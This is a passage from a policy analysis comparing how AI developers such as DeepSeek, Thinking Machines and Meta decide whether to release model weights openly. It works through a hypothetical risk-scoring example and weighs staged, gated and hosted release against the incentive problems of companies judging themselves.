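A hypothetical company tests the worst-case version of a new model on 100 tasks in each of three risk areas. It applies both DeepSeek's tiers and the Concordia AI and Z.AI zones. To use the zones, it has to turn the yellow and red lines into scores, and it chooses 50 and 75 for open-weight release.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight rival | Leading hosted rival | DeepSeek tier | Zone |
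|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 62 | 66 | 80 | L1 | Yellow |
| Biology | 45 | 40 | 58 | L2 | Green |
| Manipulation | 30 | 22 | 28 | L3 | Green |

The two rules rank the risk areas in opposite orders. Under DeepSeek's tiers, manipulation needs the most scrutiny because the new model beats every rival in that area. The committee would probably still approve publication, since the model solves only 30 tasks, far below the red line. Hacking would need only the ordinary assessment. Under the zones, hacking is the only concern, and the company would have to withhold the weights and release the model in stages.

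If the company only wanted to host the model, it might set the yellow line at 65. The hacking score of 62 would then be in the green zone, and the company could launch the service with standard safeguards.

Each rule allows the decision that the other would normally produce. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds little risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply, so an assessor might treat the hacking score more leniently because criminals can already download a model that scores 66. DeepSeek could refuse to publish an L1 model whose remaining risk it considered unacceptable. But the choice of rule also affects which risks get attention. Staff following DeepSeek's tiers would spend most of their time on manipulation and biology, and could easily accept the hacking result without much scrutiny.

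### Three other approaches

In its July 2026 proposal, Thinking Machines would decide how to release a model by judging whether it is safe and whether the people who would have to defend against it are ready. At each step, the company would choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports. It might first give a small group access through an API, then give the public monitored access, and finally publish the weights. Between these stages, vetted security teams could fine-tune the model to build defences, and vetted researchers could examine its internal workings.

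Hosted fine-tuning is an important step in the proposal. Users train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's servers. This gives them much of the benefit of open weights, and the provider can still watch for abuse and cut people off. But users can do more harm with fine-tuning than with prompts alone. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this step as well as a safety argument for it.

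Thinking Machines applied a simpler rule to its own Inkling and Inkling-Small models. It asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations tested Inkling, and the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. Those versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking tasks. The company also considered whether the models' ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising them, would make existing dangers easier to exploit. DeepSeek's tiers, which compare only capability, could miss that kind of risk.

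*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that a model's openness should depend on how well its developer has demonstrated its safety. Most models would stay freely downloadable. A model above the safety threshold but valuable to science would go only to researchers with verified credentials, as with sensitive medical data at the UK Biobank. Others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

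Özcan and colleagues' proposal differs from the companies' rules mainly in that government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They argue that separate company standards let one developer publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They contrast Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which the company flagged in 2025 as potentially high-risk for weapons development, with an open-weight DeepSeek model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison shows that nobody had applied a common test, but not that the DeepSeek model was more dangerous, because the benchmarks didn't measure weapons risk.

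Verified downloads can leak. In 2023, one recipient was enough to make the weights of Meta's LLaMA public. A sandbox avoids this risk but costs money to run. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* presents the same proposal and adds that assessors should judge a release under current conditions and say which further safeguards would make it safe.

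Meta's current policy is the second version of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Tse and colleagues cite it to support their claim that developers themselves acknowledge that methods for monitoring published models are immature. This immaturity is a reason for a larger safety margin before release. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues criticised Meta for releasing Llama 4 without publishing an assessment of it against the framework in force at the time, which did not commit Meta to disclose one. In 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. That decision could reflect a tiered safety rule or a plan to charge for the better model.

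| Proposal | What the developer compares the model with | Who decides | Alternatives to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | Red and yellow lines, adjusted for users, setting and resilience | The developer | Staged, gated or hosted release; suspension |
| DeepSeek's policy | Rival models, then red lines at L2 and L3 | Its ethics committee at L2 and L3 | A pause, another version, or removal of abilities |
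| Thinking Machines | Existing open-weight models, and how ready defenders are | The developer | Hosted use, hosted fine-tuning, access for vetted researchers |
| Özcan and colleagues | Shared thresholds developed by safety institutes | The developer, following outside standards | Verified downloads, sandboxes, or no open release |

### When rivals raise the limit

A tier that depends on rivals' models moves whenever those models improve, so the least cautious publisher would in effect set the standard for everyone else. Suppose that a year after the invented release, a competitor publishes a model that solves 78 of the hacking tasks, and the company's next model solves 77. Under DeepSeek's tiers, the company's model is L1 and needs only the ordinary assessment, although it is above the red line of 75.

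A company can even raise its own limit. If DeepSeek publishes an L2 model that becomes the strongest available to download in some area, its next model could presumably qualify as L1 by being slightly weaker in that area.

The argument for such tiers is that withholding the second model would achieve little, because criminals already have one that scores 78. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and it is sound as long as the new model isn't cheaper or easier to misuse. DeepSeek also has to record how much each release adds to cumulative risk, which should make a gradual increase visible. But this record won't limit releases unless the company sets a total it will not exceed, and no such limit appears in the accounts of the policy.

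DeepSeek could largely solve the problem by applying its red lines at every tier, so that it could not use a comparison with rivals to justify releasing a model above them. But it would then sometimes withhold a useful model while a more dangerous one was freely available. That might not be worthwhile for hacking, where defenders need good tools too, but it seems worthwhile for biological weapons, because defences against them take far longer to build.

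### Companies that judge themselves

刘 doubts that companies will keep safety commitments they wrote themselves when those commitments conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek's committee supports that doubt because its members come from the company's own teams, including the product team. Separating evaluators from release managers helps, but both still work for the same employer.

Companies have some answers to this. DeepSeek commissioned an outside evaluation and promises to summarise such results in its model cards. Thinking Machines named its four outside testers and said what each one tested. Companies also know their models better than any regulator does, and a bad release would damage their reputation. In some jurisdictions, publishing a safety framework can make the promises in it legally enforceable.

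Outside testing is useful only if the testers are independent. Concordia AI wrote one framework with Z.AI, helped write the red lines that DeepSeek refers to, and evaluated DeepSeek's model at the company's request. This doesn't make its work unreliable, and it published an embarrassing result from its evaluation of DeepSeek. But when the same few organisations write the rules and test the companies, errors in the rules are less likely to be found. The proposal by Özcan and colleagues addresses this problem better than the companies' rules do, though a government institute can only advise against a release, not prevent it.

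### Margins without numbers

DeepSeek requires a margin of safety at L3 but has set no fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses, according to ChinaTechNews. 程 asks how anyone will quantify the margin. If the company can call any margin sufficient, the strictest tier could permit almost anything.

It is reasonable to object to fixed numerical limits, because test scores are only rough guides to real harm and developers might tune a model to score just below a published limit. A written judgement that explains the uncertainty can be more honest than a precise figure with little evidence to support it.

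But a developer can estimate a margin without pretending that the estimate is exact. In the earlier example, the company stated its allowance for test error, the improvement it expected each month and how long it expected people to use the weights. Someone who thought two years was too short could recalculate the margin with a longer period. DeepSeek could publish estimates of this kind without revealing anything useful to an attacker. It could also state its margin before releasing the weights and later report whether people had managed to do more with the model than it expected.

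### Whether stages only delay publication

GLM-5.3 was released in stages, first to security partners and eventually to the public as a free download. If every staged release ends that way, staging only briefly delays criminals' access to the model. Thinking Machines replies that its stages are not a fixed sequence and need not end in published weights. It also argues that a model held back today may become safer to publish as defences improve.

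Delaying the release of weights can be worthwhile even if they are eventually published, provided defenders can use the time. If a software fix takes 165 days to write and deliver to customers, as in the earlier example, a 30-day stage gives defenders time to find flaws and start on the fixes, but most customers will still be exposed when the weights are published. Companies therefore have to base the length of a stage on how long the defensive work takes. Long stages also have a drawback, according to Thinking Machines, because models improve so quickly that lessons from a slow stage may be out of date by the time anyone can apply them.

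A stage in a release is a real test only if the developer has decided beforehand what would stop the release. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet defined what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should halt progress, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans to publish these criteria later. Until a company publishes such criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether it would ever have withheld the weights or was only following a marketing schedule.
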